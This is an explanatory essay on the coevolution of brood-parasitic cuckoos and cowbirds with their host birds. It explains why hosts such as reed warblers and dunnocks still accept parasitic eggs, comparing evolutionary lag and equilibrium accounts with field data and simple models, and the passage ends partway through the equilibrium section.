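# Why evolved perceptual defences stay incomplete after long arms races

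## The puzzle of hosts that still raise cuckoos

The reed warbler (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus*), a small songbird that nests in European reed beds, is a regular host of the common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*). A pair of warblers will feed a cuckoo chick in the nest for about 20 days and for another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their own weight. None of their own young from that nest survive. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, asked whether such behaviour is a time lag, which will end when the hosts' descendants evolve better defences, or a stable outcome that reflects limits on how birds guide their behaviour.

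The cuckoo is a brood parasite, meaning that it lays its eggs in another bird's nest and leaves the host to raise the young. About 100 bird species, or 1% of the total, reproduce only in this way. *Genomic resources for comparative analyses of obligate avian brood parasitism* (Carroll, Ricemeyer and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit to seven separate origins. Cuckoos are the largest group. According to *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China*, nearly 60 of the 144 species in the cuckoo family depend entirely on hosts. The other parasites are the honeyguides, a group of African finches, one species of duck, and the cowbirds of the Americas, which are second in importance to cuckoos for the questions below.

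### How a cuckoo takes over a nest

Each female common cuckoo tends to favour one host species and lays eggs that more or less match that host's. Ornithologists call these host-specific lines gentes (singular gens), and they recognise at least fifteen types of cuckoo egg in Europe. A female lays about eight eggs in a season, each in a different nest. She arrives in the late afternoon, during the host's laying period, and takes less than ten seconds to remove one host egg and lay her own in its place.

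*Why cuckoos remove host eggs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives more exact laying times, from films of common cuckoos at the nests of Oriental reed warblers in northern China. Laying took 5.1 seconds on average when the nest held eggs and 8.1 seconds when it was empty. Cuckoos laid faster when they could bite on something, whether a host egg or a blue stick placed there by the researchers, who suspect that egg removal is mostly a by-product of the biting. A cuckoo has reason to hurry because hosts attack, and observers have found dead female cuckoos under the nests of great reed warblers, a larger host.

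The cuckoo's egg needs a day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it usually hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the host's eggs and any hatchlings out of the nest. The host parents then raise only the cuckoo.

A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg ordinarily loses its entire brood, but some of a host's young may survive alongside a brown-headed cowbird chick, which grows up beside them. This North American generalist uses more than 200 host species, and large species lose less than small ones.

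### The arms race and the places where hosts defend

Cuckoos and their hosts have shaped each other's evolution. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described the general process. An adaptation in one lineage may change the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation, or arms race. Dawkins and Krebs used brood parasites and their hosts as their example of an asymmetric race between species, in which the two sides evolve different things, in this case deception by the parasite and detection by the host.

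An arms race need not end in a complete defence. Dawkins and Krebs considered several ways it could end. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and so prevent the other from reaching one. Both may settle at a local optimum that suits them equally, or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end.

A host can defend itself against the adult parasite, the egg or the chick. It can mob or attack the adult, which lowers the chance that the cuckoo lays. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, point out that this carries some danger because cuckoos look like hawks, and a warbler that approaches a hawk by mistake may die. A host can also throw out the parasite's egg, or desert the clutch and start again. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* describes a slower defence, in which the host's own eggs can evolve to look less like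 the parasite's, so that a foreign egg becomes easier to pick out. Once the chick has hatched, the host can refuse to feed it or remove it from the nest.

Cuckoos lay in the afternoon, in the middle of the host's laying period, and leave within seconds. This routine avoids the cues that make reed warblers more likely to reject an egg. In experiments with artificial eggs, Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke found that reed warblers rejected more eggs that appeared before they had begun their own clutch, or at dawn, when the warblers themselves lay. They also rejected more after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest.

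### How researchers test egg rejection

Naturalists were putting foreign eggs into nests early in the nineteenth century, but *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* dates the first properly designed experiments to the ornithologist Stephen Rothstein's work in the 1970s. In these experiments, a researcher adds a model egg to a nest and later checks whether the host has kept it.

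In the long-running study of reed warblers at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England, researchers tested the birds' responses with model cuckoo eggs. Thorogood and Davies describe resin models of the same size and mass as a real cuckoo egg, painted in three patterns. Two of them, plain blue and pale grey with brown speckles, copied the eggs of cuckoos that use other hosts and looked clearly different from a warbler's. The third, green with heavy green spots, was mimetic, meaning that it resembled the host's own egg. The researchers put one model in each nest, mostly on the day the fourth warbler egg appeared, and checked every other day. They scored the model as rejected if it had gone or the warblers had deserted the clutch, and as accepted if the birds were still incubating it six days after the clutch was complete. Real cuckoos take a host egg, but an early trial found that removing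 one made no difference to the warblers' response, so later experimenters added the model without removing an egg.

In 1985 and 1986, warblers that had seen no cuckoo at the nest rejected 31 of 42 non-mimetic model eggs but only 1 of 25 mimetic ones. The low rejection rate for mimetic eggs also serves as a control, because if the birds had often deserted nests for other reasons, more of those eggs would have been counted as rejected.

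Model eggs are imperfect substitutes for real ones, because a host cannot puncture resin and paint that looks right to a person may look wrong to a bird, whose colour vision is different. Yet hosts' rejection of non-mimetic models predicts how closely the real eggs of each cuckoo gens match those of its host when researchers calculate the match for bird vision. This relationship would be hard to explain if the birds were responding only to some oddity of the models.

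### How uneven the defence is

The drongos that the African cuckoo parasitises are at one extreme. Across the population, the cuckoo's eggs match drongo eggs almost perfectly, but each drongo lays such distinctive eggs that a cuckoo egg placed at random seldom matches the clutch it lands in. The simulations in *When perfection isn't enough* predict that drongos reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs, but would reject only 35.9% if all drongos laid the same egg.

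The dunnock (*Prunella modularis*), a common garden bird in Britain, lays plain turquoise blue eggs, yet it incubates the pale brown, densely spotted eggs that cuckoos add to its nest. It is one of the cuckoo's favourite British hosts, and it is parasitised about as often as hosts that have evolved to reject cuckoo eggs. The cuckoos that use dunnocks have not evolved eggs of a matching colour, presumably because they have not needed to.

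Davies collected results of this kind for 109 host species on four continents. He called a species an acceptor if it rejected fewer than 25% of non-mimetic eggs, a rejecter if it rejected more than 75%, and intermediate otherwise.

| Hosts of | Species | Acceptors | Intermediate | Rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos (Europe and southern Africa) | 58 | 15 | 17 | 26 |
| Cowbirds (North and South America) | 51 | 27 | 5 | 19 |

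More than half of the cowbird hosts and about a quarter of the cuckoo hosts keep eggs that look nothing like their own. Cowbird hosts also divide more sharply than cuckoo hosts into acceptors and rejecters, with few species in between. Any explanation of incomplete defence has to account for this difference as well as the overall number of acceptors.

The counts are approximate because studies used different model eggs and had no standard definition of "non-mimetic" for each host. A species' average also hides variation between places and over time. At Wicken Fen in 2012, after cuckoos had become scarce, reed warblers rejected only 11 of 59 non-mimetic eggs, which would make that population an acceptor by Davies's cut-off. But the differences between species are not just a product of the methods used. Researchers tested sixteen cuckoo hosts in both Britain and Norway, and the two sets of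 rejection rates agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.82).

Defences are also uneven within an individual host. A reed warbler that throws out a badly matched egg will accept a cuckoo chick, whose gape is much brighter and redder than that of the warbler's own nestlings.

### Why rejection looks like a defence against parasites

The best evidence that egg rejection evolved in response to cuckoos, and is not just a by-product of sharper eyesight or tidier habits in some species, comes from birds that a cuckoo cannot use as hosts. Some nest in holes that a laying cuckoo cannot enter, and others feed their chicks on seeds, on which a young cuckoo cannot live. Davies reports that these unsuitable hosts show little or no rejection of odd eggs, and researchers have found the pattern in Britain, Norway and Namibia. If rejection were only a by-product, there would be no reason for it to be missing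 in just these birds.

Mobbing follows the same pattern. Unsuitable hosts show little aggression to a stuffed cuckoo, while reed warblers attack one at close quarters. Reed warblers mob hawks only from a safe distance, and they stop attacking cuckoos once their own young have fledged, when cuckoos are no longer a threat.

Many birds lay in the nests of their own species, and *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* describes a rival explanation in which this, rather than parasitism by cuckoos, led some lineages, particularly thrushes, to evolve egg rejection. This may well be right for some of them, since egg rejection does occur in species that no other species now parasitises. It fits the wider pattern less well. Parasitism within a species does not obviously explain why seed-eaters and birds that nest in holes inaccessible to cuckoos lack the defence, since members of their own species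 can still lay in their nests.

### How old the contest is

Hosts' incomplete defences are puzzling because cuckoos are not recent parasites, though the dates need to be read with care. Carroll and colleagues compared 4,491 stretches of DNA across 52 bird species and used fossils to convert the differences into years. A lineage must have become parasitic after it split from its nearest nest-building relatives, which gives a maximum age, and before its living parasitic members split from one another, which gives a minimum. For cowbirds, this gives a range of 1.6 to 4.5 million years. For the large group of cuckoos that includes the common cuckoo, the maximum is 30.5 million years, but the team could give no minimum because it had sampled only one species of that group.

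Genetic differences within the common cuckoo give a rough minimum age for its parasitism. Fossøy, Sorenson and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs*, found that females that lay plain blue eggs belong to a maternal line that separated from other common cuckoos about 2.6 million years ago, give or take 0.8 million. The birds on both sides of that split are parasites, so the habit is very probably at least that old.

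None of this shows when the arms race between cuckoos and a particular host began. The European cuckoos that lay blue eggs, mostly in redstart nests, split from their Asian relatives only about 670,000 years ago. A later split within the Asian line, about 440,000 years ago, seems to coincide with a change of host and the loss of the blue egg. Fossøy and colleagues knew of no other gens whose females all descend from a single maternal line unique to that gens. If egg colour also passes from mother to daughter in the other gentes, cuckoos have taken up each of their hosts several times, in different places, and the arms race with the reed warbler or the dunnock has no single starting date.

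Some pairings of parasite and host are very young. By the 1990s, common cuckoos in Japan had only recently begun to use the azure-winged magpie, and brown-headed cowbirds have met many new hosts in the past two hundred years as farming opened up the North American forests. The age of a parasite's lineage therefore cannot by itself show how long a given host has had to respond.

Biologists have four main explanations for why defences remain incomplete. The first, evolutionary lag, is that a better defence would benefit hosts but has not yet arisen or spread. The second, evolutionary equilibrium, is that the present defence is already the best available given all its drawbacks, including the loss of the host's own eggs when it throws them out by mistake. The third, unequal selection, is that parasites evolve faster and stay ahead because failing to deceive a host harms a parasite more than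 failing to detect a parasite harms a host, and because many hosts never encounter a parasite. The fourth is that a recognition system relies on a limited set of cues and cannot handle every possible stimulus, so there is always some signal for a parasite to exploit.

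## The case for lag: a better defence has not yet spread

According to the lag explanation, a dunnock that threw out cuckoo eggs would leave more young than one that kept them, and dunnocks accept the eggs only because rejection has not yet spread. Davies describes two proposed reasons for the delay. Rothstein proposed that species that accept parasitic eggs lack the genetic variation from which rejection could evolve. Davies and Brooke proposed that the variation may exist, but that selection takes a long time to spread rejection when parasites visit few nests. Nearly every bird should accept if the variation is missing, but if rejection is spreading, some birds should already reject and their share should grow over the generations.

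### When no bird carries the variant

The idea of missing variation came out of field experiments. In *An Experimental and Teleonomic Investigation of Avian Brood Parasitism* (1975), Rothstein described putting plaster cowbird eggs, and occasionally real ones, into 640 nests of 43 North American species. The species with enough data fell into two groups, 7 rejecters and 23 acceptors. At least 88% of nesting pairs in each rejecter species got rid of the egg, compared with at most 42% in any acceptor species, and usually far fewer. Eastern kingbirds rejected it at all 33 nests, while eastern phoebes, which belong to the same family, kept it at 47 of 50.

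Rothstein then looked for a factor that separated the two groups, including how often cowbirds parasitise each species, how much harm they do, how easily the host could tell the eggs apart, and whether its bill could manage a cowbird egg. None of the factors he considered divided the species cleanly. The phoebe was especially hard to explain. Its nests are easy to find and cowbirds often use them, its eggs are easy to tell from a cowbird's, and virtually no phoebe chicks survive once a cowbird has hatched beside them. Lack of strength does not explain why phoebes keep the eggs, since they also kept all 11 miniature cowbird eggs that Rothstein gave them, and one phoebe removed an egg much larger than a cowbird's. He concluded that the difference may be due to chance, with the necessary mutation having appeared in kingbirds but not yet in phoebes.

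Egg ejection may be hard to evolve, even though nearly all songbirds already carry eggshells and droppings out of the nest and would only need to make the same movements earlier in the season, with a foreign egg. This small change in behaviour may require changes in several genes. Having only some of them would bring no benefit, because a bird either removes the egg or fails to, so selection could not build them up one at a time. They would all have to come together in one bird by luck. Rothstein doubted that this could explain why some species reject foreign eggs and others accept them, because close relatives presumably have similar genetics. For example, American robins reject cowbird eggs, but wood thrushes, from the same family, accept them.

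Some species may wait longer than others for a useful mutation. A small population produces fewer mutations, and Kirtland's warbler, which suffers badly from cowbirds, numbered only about 400 birds when Rothstein wrote. Bill size may matter too. The first birds to try ejecting an egg would probably be clumsy, and a clumsy attempt is more likely to succeed with a large bill. Luro and Hauber (2020) extend this idea to eyesight. A host that cannot easily see the difference between its own eggs and a foreign one, or cannot easily lift the foreign one, may take longer to evolve rejection even though it suffers from raising the parasite.

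Missing variation is hard to test as an explanation. A biologist who finds no rejecters in a species cannot tell whether the variant never arose or arose and disappeared because rejection gave no net benefit.

### How long a good defence takes to spread

If a few birds already reject, the speed at which the defence spreads depends mainly on how often parasites turn up. Davies's figures for the reed warbler allow a rough calculation. A pair lays four eggs, and cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests in Britain. Counting success in eggs, an acceptor gets four from a clean nest and none from a parasitised one. A rejecter also gets four from a clean nest, but saves only 2.5 on average from a parasitised one, because the cuckoo has taken one egg and the warbler breaks an average of half an egg while removing the cuckoo's. The average success per nest is therefore:

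- acceptor: 0.94 × 4 + 0.06 × 0 = 3.76
- rejecter: 0.94 × 4 + 0.06 × 2.5 = 3.91

The rejecter's advantage is about 4% (3.91 / 3.76). Rothstein's rough measure, which compares success only in parasitised nests and multiplies the result by the parasitism rate, would give 6%.

The simplest genetic model is haploid, meaning that each bird carries a single copy of the gene in question. In such a model the ratio of rejecters to acceptors grows by the same factor, *w*, in every generation. If *p* is the share of rejecters, then after *t* generations:

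*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) = *w*ᵗ × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)

For rejecters to go from 0.1% of the population to 99%, the ratio of rejecters to accepters has to grow about 99,000-fold. At 4% growth per generation, that takes about 300 generations. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of parasitism, with the warbler's clutch size and losses unchanged.

| Nests parasitised | Rejecter's advantage | Generations from 0.1% to 99% rejecters | Generations between 25% and 75% |
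|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 3,700 | 700 |
| 6% | 4% | 300 | 56 |
| 25% | 21% | 60 | 12 |
| 50% | 63% | 24 | 5 |

These figures measure fitness by a season's success, hold the parasitism rate constant, and count broken eggs as the only loss from rejection. A bird that sometimes threw out its own eggs by mistake would gain less from rejecting, and might lose. Genetics could also matter a good deal. A recessive variant, which affects only birds that inherit two copies, would have no effect in most of its early carriers, and the standard formula then gives about 25,000 generations at 6% parasitism.

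Songbird generations last from one to a few years, so in the simple model rejection would take centuries to spread if 6% of nests were parasitised, and roughly four to ten thousand years if 0.5% were. Slow spread is therefore a good explanation for incomplete defences in hosts that met their parasite recently, including the many species that cowbirds have reached in the past two hundred years. If a host and parasite have been paired for hundreds of thousands of years, it is a poor explanation unless parasitism has been very rare or the rejection variant is recessive. Lag in an old host that is parasitised regularly must be due to a lack of genetic variation for rejection or to some other cause.

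Selection for a better defence can also be weak because parasitism does little harm. The splendid fairy-wren of Western Australia has a long breeding season, so a pair that has raised a cuckoo still has time to nest again. Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem, in *Acceptance by the splendid fairy-wren of parasitism by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo*, point out that the benefit of rejection may then be so small that the host is still lagging after a long history with the cuckoo. But a small benefit also makes the equilibrium explanation more plausible, because even a slight disadvantage of rejection would cancel it. They conclude that the evidence on the fairy-wren is not enough to choose between the two explanations.

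Weak selection also makes the variant more likely to be missing. A new variant starts in one bird and can vanish if that bird happens to die young. By a standard approximation, its chance of escaping this early loss is about twice its advantage. That chance is 8% when 6% of nests are parasitised, and 0.6% when 0.5% are. In a rarely parasitised host, rejecters might therefore arise many times before any line of them lasts.

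### Old and new hosts of the cowbird

The spread of the brown-headed cowbird made a test of lag possible. Cowbirds prefer open country and rarely go deep into forest. Birds of grassland and scrub have therefore lived with them for much longer than forest birds, which have met them in large numbers only since people broke up the forests. If lag explains why defences are incomplete, grassland and scrub birds should defend themselves better than forest birds.

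Hosoi and Rothstein (2000), in *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism*, compiled published rates of desertion of parasitised nests for 60 populations of 35 host species. Non-forest species deserted significantly more often than forest species, and differences in predation, laying season length, parasitism frequency or ancestry did not account for this. Among non-forest species, those that lose more when parasitised also deserted more often, but forest species showed no such relationship. This link between losses and desertion is better evidence for lag than the difference between habitats, because forest birds could differ from other birds for many reasons, whereas lag specifically predicts that defences will match losses only where selection has had time to work.

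The finding was about desertion, although Davies described it as one about rejection in general. Hosoi and Rothstein concluded that few hosts, if any, desert because of the cowbird's egg, and they suggest that the birds may be reacting to the adult cowbird. Their result therefore supports lag in desertion but provides little evidence about egg recognition.

Desertion can also be a response to something other than parasitism. *Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers* reports that the warblers deserted about 6% of 560 nests that cowbirds parasitised during laying, but 56% of 151 nests parasitised before the first warbler egg. The early desertion does not seem to be a specific response to parasitism, because before laying the warblers also deserted 60–70% of nests to which researchers had added a cowbird egg, a warbler egg or a die. During laying, none of these objects made them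 leave. The researchers suggest that lag may explain why the warblers do not respond to parasitism, since the species has probably met cowbirds only recently.

The evidence on egg ejection is mixed. In 1975, Rothstein checked whether rejecters came from the Great Plains, where cowbirds lived before European settlers cleared the eastern forests. All the rejecters bred there, but so did 20 of the 23 acceptors. Two birds of open grassland, the eastern meadowlark and the vesper sparrow, should have had the longest exposure to cowbirds, yet both were acceptors, though he tested only three nests of each.

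A later review by Peer, *An experimental investigation of egg rejection behavior in the grackles, Quiscalus*, was more favourable to lag. He found that egg rejection was correlated with how long a host had been in contact with cowbirds, and with the host's body size, bill size and the group of birds it belongs to. He concluded that lag explains why most hosts accept cowbird eggs, although hosts whose own eggs resemble a cowbird's may be at equilibrium.

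The link with bill size may arise because a small bill slows the evolution of ejection, as Rothstein suggested, or because it makes ejection more harmful to the host than acceptance. Evidence from Europe counts against a simple physical limit. The Spanish ornithologist Manuel Soler finds that small hosts there have often evolved successful resistance, whereas in North America mostly medium-sized and large hosts have. Small North American hosts may have had less time to evolve it.

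In Peer's experiments with grackles, a group of American blackbirds, great-tailed grackles rejected every model cowbird egg. So did a population of boat-tailed grackles, a closely related species that has gone without parasitism for at least 10,000 years. In the haploid model, a fitness loss of just 1% per generation would have reduced rejecters from 99% of the population to 0.1% in about 1,150 generations. The ability to reject must therefore reduce these birds' fitness very little when there are no parasites. If it reduces other hosts' fitness as little, acceptance is hard to explain as their best choice, and lag becomes more likely. The common grackle, however, has lost most of its rejection behaviour. Its eggs vary so much within a clutch that a rejecter might well throw out its own.

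Peer (2004), in *Fate of Grackle (Quiscalus spp.) Defenses in the Absence of Brood Parasitism*, points out that parasites will find it hard to return to old hosts if those hosts keep their defences. Davies suggested that a cuckoo whose hosts evolve rejection may do better to switch to a new species, which starts the arms race again. Lag could then be a lasting feature of brood parasitism even if no single host lagged for very long, because some hosts would always be early in the arms race.

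### Why few cowbird hosts are in between

Davies's counts show far fewer intermediate species among cowbird hosts than among cuckoo hosts. On the lag explanation, this is because rejection spreads faster in cowbird hosts, which tend to be parasitised more heavily. In Rothstein's survey, the rate reached 25–75% of nests for the song sparrow and the red-eyed vireo. At 25%, with losses as heavy as a reed warbler's, rejecters go from a quarter of the population to three quarters in about 12 generations, compared with 56 at the reed warbler's 6%. A survey of many species at one time will therefore find fewer cowbird hosts than cuckoo hosts in the middle of the change. The large number of acceptors among cowbird hosts also fits the lag explanation, since many of them are new hosts.

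Eastern bluebirds are one exception. *Eastern Bluebirds Eject Brown-headed Cowbird Eggs* (2006) reports that they ejected 65% of 20 cowbird eggs. Because they nest in dark holes, they may have failed to see some of the eggs, in which case the figure understates how far ejection has spread through the species.

A more serious difficulty is that a model without lag produces the same pattern. *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites* (Takasu 1999) considers a parasite that uses many host species at once. As the hosts with most to gain evolve rejection, the parasite becomes scarcer, until rejection no longer gives the other hosts a net benefit. All but one of the host species end up with either no rejecters or only rejecters. The shortage of cowbird hosts with intermediate rejection rates is therefore compatible with lag, but is only weak evidence for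 lag over equilibrium.

### Whether rejection has risen by evolution

If some hosts are still evolving rejection, biologists might hope to see it increase, and they have seen this in two species. In Spain, magpies' rejection of non-mimetic eggs rose by 28% in nine years, as great spotted cuckoos went from parasitising 40% of nests to 60%. In Japan, azure-winged magpies came to reject more eggs over about a decade, as common cuckoos parasitised them more.

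However, individual birds may have changed their behaviour without any change in the population's genes. A magpie could reject more eggs simply because it meets more cuckoos. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen became less likely to reject eggs as cuckoos declined there, and according to Davies the change was too fast to be genetic.

The magpies' increase in rejection could have evolved within nine years. In the haploid model, rejecters rise from 40% of the population to 68% in two or three generations if half of all nests are parasitised and losses are like the reed warbler's. Magpies can raise some of their own young beside a great spotted cuckoo, so rejection would benefit them less and spread more slowly, but nine years could still be enough. Davies reports no genetic test for either species, so evolution and flexibility both remain possible explanations. Flexibility doesn't explain why the eastern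 phoebe keeps almost every cowbird egg even though cowbirds parasitise it often.

Davies proposed a different test based on the age of each cuckoo gens. If the lag explanation is right, the youngest gentes should have the least discriminating hosts and lay the most poorly matched eggs. But dating the gentes has been difficult because most have no known maternal line of their own.

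## The case for equilibrium: defence has a price

According to the equilibrium explanation, a host that keeps a cuckoo's egg may be doing the best it can. Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1979 that parasites might punish hosts that reject their eggs. He later argued, with Arnon Lotem and Hiroshi Nakamura, that hosts trying to remove a cuckoo's egg sometimes throw out their own, and that these mistakes can do more harm than the cuckoo. In Fugo Takasu's models, rejection stops spreading because it makes parasites scarce. Lesley and Michael Brooker, who studied splendid fairy-wrens for 17 years, argued that birds with a long breeding season lose little by accepting a parasite's egg.

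Acceptance can be the better option only if rejection harms the host in some way. The Brookers at first tried to explain acceptance without such harm. A bronze-cuckoo removes one egg when it lays, so a pair of fairy-wrens that throws out the cuckoo's egg raises two young instead of the usual three. Suppose pairs stop breeding once they have more than three young. A pair that accepts the cuckoo's egg loses its first brood but then has time to raise two full ones, for a total of six young, while a pair that rejects it raises two, then three, and stops at five.

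Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem showed that this result depends on the stopping point. If pairs stop once they have more than two young, a pair that accepts ends with three, while one that rejects still reaches five. A pair could also desert the parasitised nest at once and avoid the work of raising a cuckoo. In their reply, the Brookers agreed that acceptance cannot be better for a pair than rejection unless rejection has some drawback.

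### What rejection costs a reed warbler

In the calculation for the lag explanation, rejecters had a 4% advantage when cuckoos parasitised 6% of nests. That calculation assumed that a warbler always removes the right egg. In 1996 Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik worked out what happens when the cuckoo's egg is mimetic and the warbler sometimes makes a recognition error, throwing out its own egg and keeping the cuckoo's. Davies gives the payoffs, counted in eggs:

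| | Clean nest | Parasitised nest |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptor | 4 | 0 |
| Rejecter | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Experiments suggested that warblers pick the wrong egg in 30% of rejections. In a parasitised nest, such a mistake leaves the cuckoo in place and the warbler gets nothing. In the other 70%, the warbler removes the cuckoo's egg and has 2.5 of its own left, so the average is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. In an unparasitised nest, a rejecter may still mistake one of its own eggs for a cuckoo's. Davies and his colleagues assumed that this also happens 30% of the time and that the warbler then loses 1.2 of its 4 eggs, so the average is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8), or about 3.6.

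Rejection therefore pays in a parasitised nest and loses in a clean one. The critical parasitism rate is the share of parasitised nests, *p*, at which the two strategies do equally well:

- 4(1 − *p*) = 3.6(1 − *p*) + 1.75*p*
- 0.4(1 − *p*) = 1.75*p*
- *p* = 0.4 / 2.15 = 0.19

A warbler does better to accept mimetic eggs when fewer than 19% of nests are parasitised. At the British average of 6%, an acceptor gets 3.76 eggs per nest and a rejecter gets 3.49, which is 7% fewer. Rejection of mimetic eggs would be declining at that rate, and more time would not help it spread.

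The critical rate depends on how often the birds make mistakes. If *e* is the error rate, a rejecter loses 1.2*e* eggs on average in a clean nest and saves 2.5(1 − *e*) in a parasitised one, so:

*p* = 1.2*e* / [1.2*e* + 2.5(1 − *e*)]

The table gives the result for several error rates. In the last column, only the error rate in clean nests varies, while the rate in parasitised nests stays at 30%. At 30% the formula gives 17% rather than Davies's 19%, because Davies rounded the payoff of 3.64 down to 3.6.

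| Error rate | Critical rate, same errors in all nests | Critical rate, only clean-nest errors changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% | 26% |

Errors in unparasitised nests matter most. A warbler that never made them would have nothing to lose by rejecting eggs, and should do so even if cuckoos were very rare and it often picked the wrong egg in parasitised nests. Yet Davies and his colleagues assumed the error rate in unparasitised nests, allowing for a wide range of losses. The Brookers' reply cites critical rates of 19–41% from the 1996 paper, and the calculation gives the upper figure if a rejecter loses 1.2 eggs in every unparasitised nest.

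The same arithmetic makes it harder to explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs. A dunnock should seldom confuse its plain blue eggs with the cuckoo's spotted brown one. If it made mistakes 1% of the time and otherwise had the same losses as a reed warbler, it should reject cuckoo eggs whenever cuckoos parasitised more than about one nest in 200. Recognition errors are therefore a much better explanation for why hosts accept good mimics than for why some hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own.

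For some hosts, the cost of rejecting a cowbird egg may instead be deserting the nest, because the egg has a thick shell and a host with a small bill may be unable to remove it. Davies notes that accepting the egg may be better than deserting if other nest sites are scarce or food is declining as the season goes on, provided that some of the host's own young survive beside the cowbird.

### How strict a host should be

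A host can fall between pure acceptance and pure rejection by tolerating small differences between eggs and rejecting large ones. How well it does depends on where it sets the threshold. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, review the biologist H. K. Reeve's 1989 theory of this choice. The theory draws on signal detection theory, the study of how to distinguish signals from noise.

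Every egg can be scored by how much it differs from the host's picture of its own eggs. The host's eggs mostly score low and the parasite's mostly score high, but the scores overlap if the parasite is a good mimic. The host will then make some mistakes wherever it sets its threshold for rejection. If it lowers the threshold, it keeps fewer of the parasite's eggs but throws out more of its own.

The best threshold depends on how common parasites are. In a simple version of the rule, a host should reject the oddest egg in its nest when

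*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*C* / *B*)

where *L* is how many times likelier such an odd egg is in a parasitised nest than in a clean one, *C* is the number of eggs lost through a mistaken rejection, and *B* is the number saved by a correct one. With the reed warbler's values of 1.2 and 2.5, *L* must be above 1.7 when cuckoos parasitise 22% of nests, above 7.5 at 6%, and above 23 at 2%. A host that rarely meets a cuckoo should therefore keep eggs that look quite suspicious, since most odd eggs will be its own.

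*Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reaches the same conclusion with a model in which both sides evolve. Hosts become more discriminating as parasitism increases and as they rely more on learning, while the parasites' eggs become better mimics. Experience can also make a host more discriminating within a single breeding attempt. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe an experiment in which great reed warblers usually accepted eggs that nearly matched their own, but rejected them more often if they had already encountered an obviously foreign egg.

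### Defences that follow the risk

If rejecting eggs harms hosts in nests that hold no cuckoo egg, hosts should reject more when they have reason to expect a cuckoo, and reed warblers do. They accepted 97% of mimetic model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs in nests where the researchers had shown them no cuckoo. When Davies and Brooke also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected 56% of mimetic eggs.

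The result fits the calculation in direction but not in detail. Seeing a cuckoo raises the risk of parasitism without making it certain because, as Davies points out, cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it. Even so, by the simple calculation, every warbler should reject once the risk passes 19%, yet the birds divided almost evenly between rejecting and accepting. They may differ in how variable their own eggs are, or in how they judge the risk. The parasitism rate at the study site also changed, from 22% of nests in 1985, slightly above the critical rate, to 9% the next year. Researchers cannot test the exact threshold without knowing how warblers estimate the risk.

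As cuckoos declined at Wicken Fen, parasitism fell from 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of non-mimetic model eggs fell from 75% to 25%.

The haploid model supports Davies's view that rejection fell too fast for the change to be genetic. For rejecters to go from 75% to 25% of a population, the ratio of rejecters to acceptors has to fall ninefold. Even with no cuckoos, this would take about 21 generations if rejecters lost 10% of their success in clean nests, as in the 1996 calculation. The actual fall took about a decade, which suggests that individual warblers adjust their behaviour to the risk.

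Other comparisons support the case for equilibrium. At Wicken Fen, rejection also declines within each breeding season as parasitism declines. Reed warblers in places without cuckoos reject fewer model eggs than those in parasitised populations nearby, and Ruiz-Raya and Soler note that such differences occur between populations that are not genetically isolated. Davies, quoted by the University of Cambridge, explains that caution benefits reed warblers because most have only one or two summers in which to breed, so a bird that throws out its own egg or deserts a good nest loses a great deal.

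Warblers relax their defences even against non-mimetic eggs, which they ought to recognise easily. One explanation is that a bird with a more tolerant threshold accepts more of every kind of egg. Another is that birds sometimes recognise a foreign egg and keep it anyway. Researchers have filmed hosts of several species pecking or touching a foreign egg, ignoring their own, and then accepting the foreign one. These birds had evidently noticed a difference.

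Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, tested the idea with blackbirds. They reasoned that a heavier egg should be no harder to recognise but riskier to remove. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that an egg's size or weight can lead hosts to keep it even when they have recognised it as foreign. A low rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a host cannot tell the eggs apart.

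Flexible defence is good evidence that rejecting eggs has some disadvantage for the host, because otherwise the host would gain nothing by relaxing its defence. It is weaker evidence about hosts that accept every foreign egg. The dunnock, for example, seems to have no defence to relax, unlike a reed warbler that accepts an egg but is able to reject eggs.

### Why rejecters need not take over

The calculations so far treat the parasitism rate as given. But hosts that reject eggs also reduce the number of parasites, because a cuckoo leaves no offspring from a nest where its egg is rejected. Takasu built this feedback into a model with one parasite species and one host species in a closed area. Each host inherits either acceptance or rejection. Acceptors raise no young from a parasitised nest, while rejecters raise some. When parasites are rare, rejecters do slightly worse than acceptors because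 of their mistakes. The two do equally well at a threshold density of parasites, which corresponds to the critical parasitism rate.

The model then runs as follows:

1. All the hosts accept at first. Parasites can breed from every nest they use and, unless hosts are scarce, they increase until parasitism is above the critical rate.
2. A few rejecters appear. They leave more young than acceptors do, so rejection spreads.
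3. Parasites find fewer nests from which they can breed. Their numbers fall, and so does the advantage of rejection.
4. Parasitism reaches the critical rate. Rejecters and acceptors now leave equal numbers of young, and neither type gains on the other.

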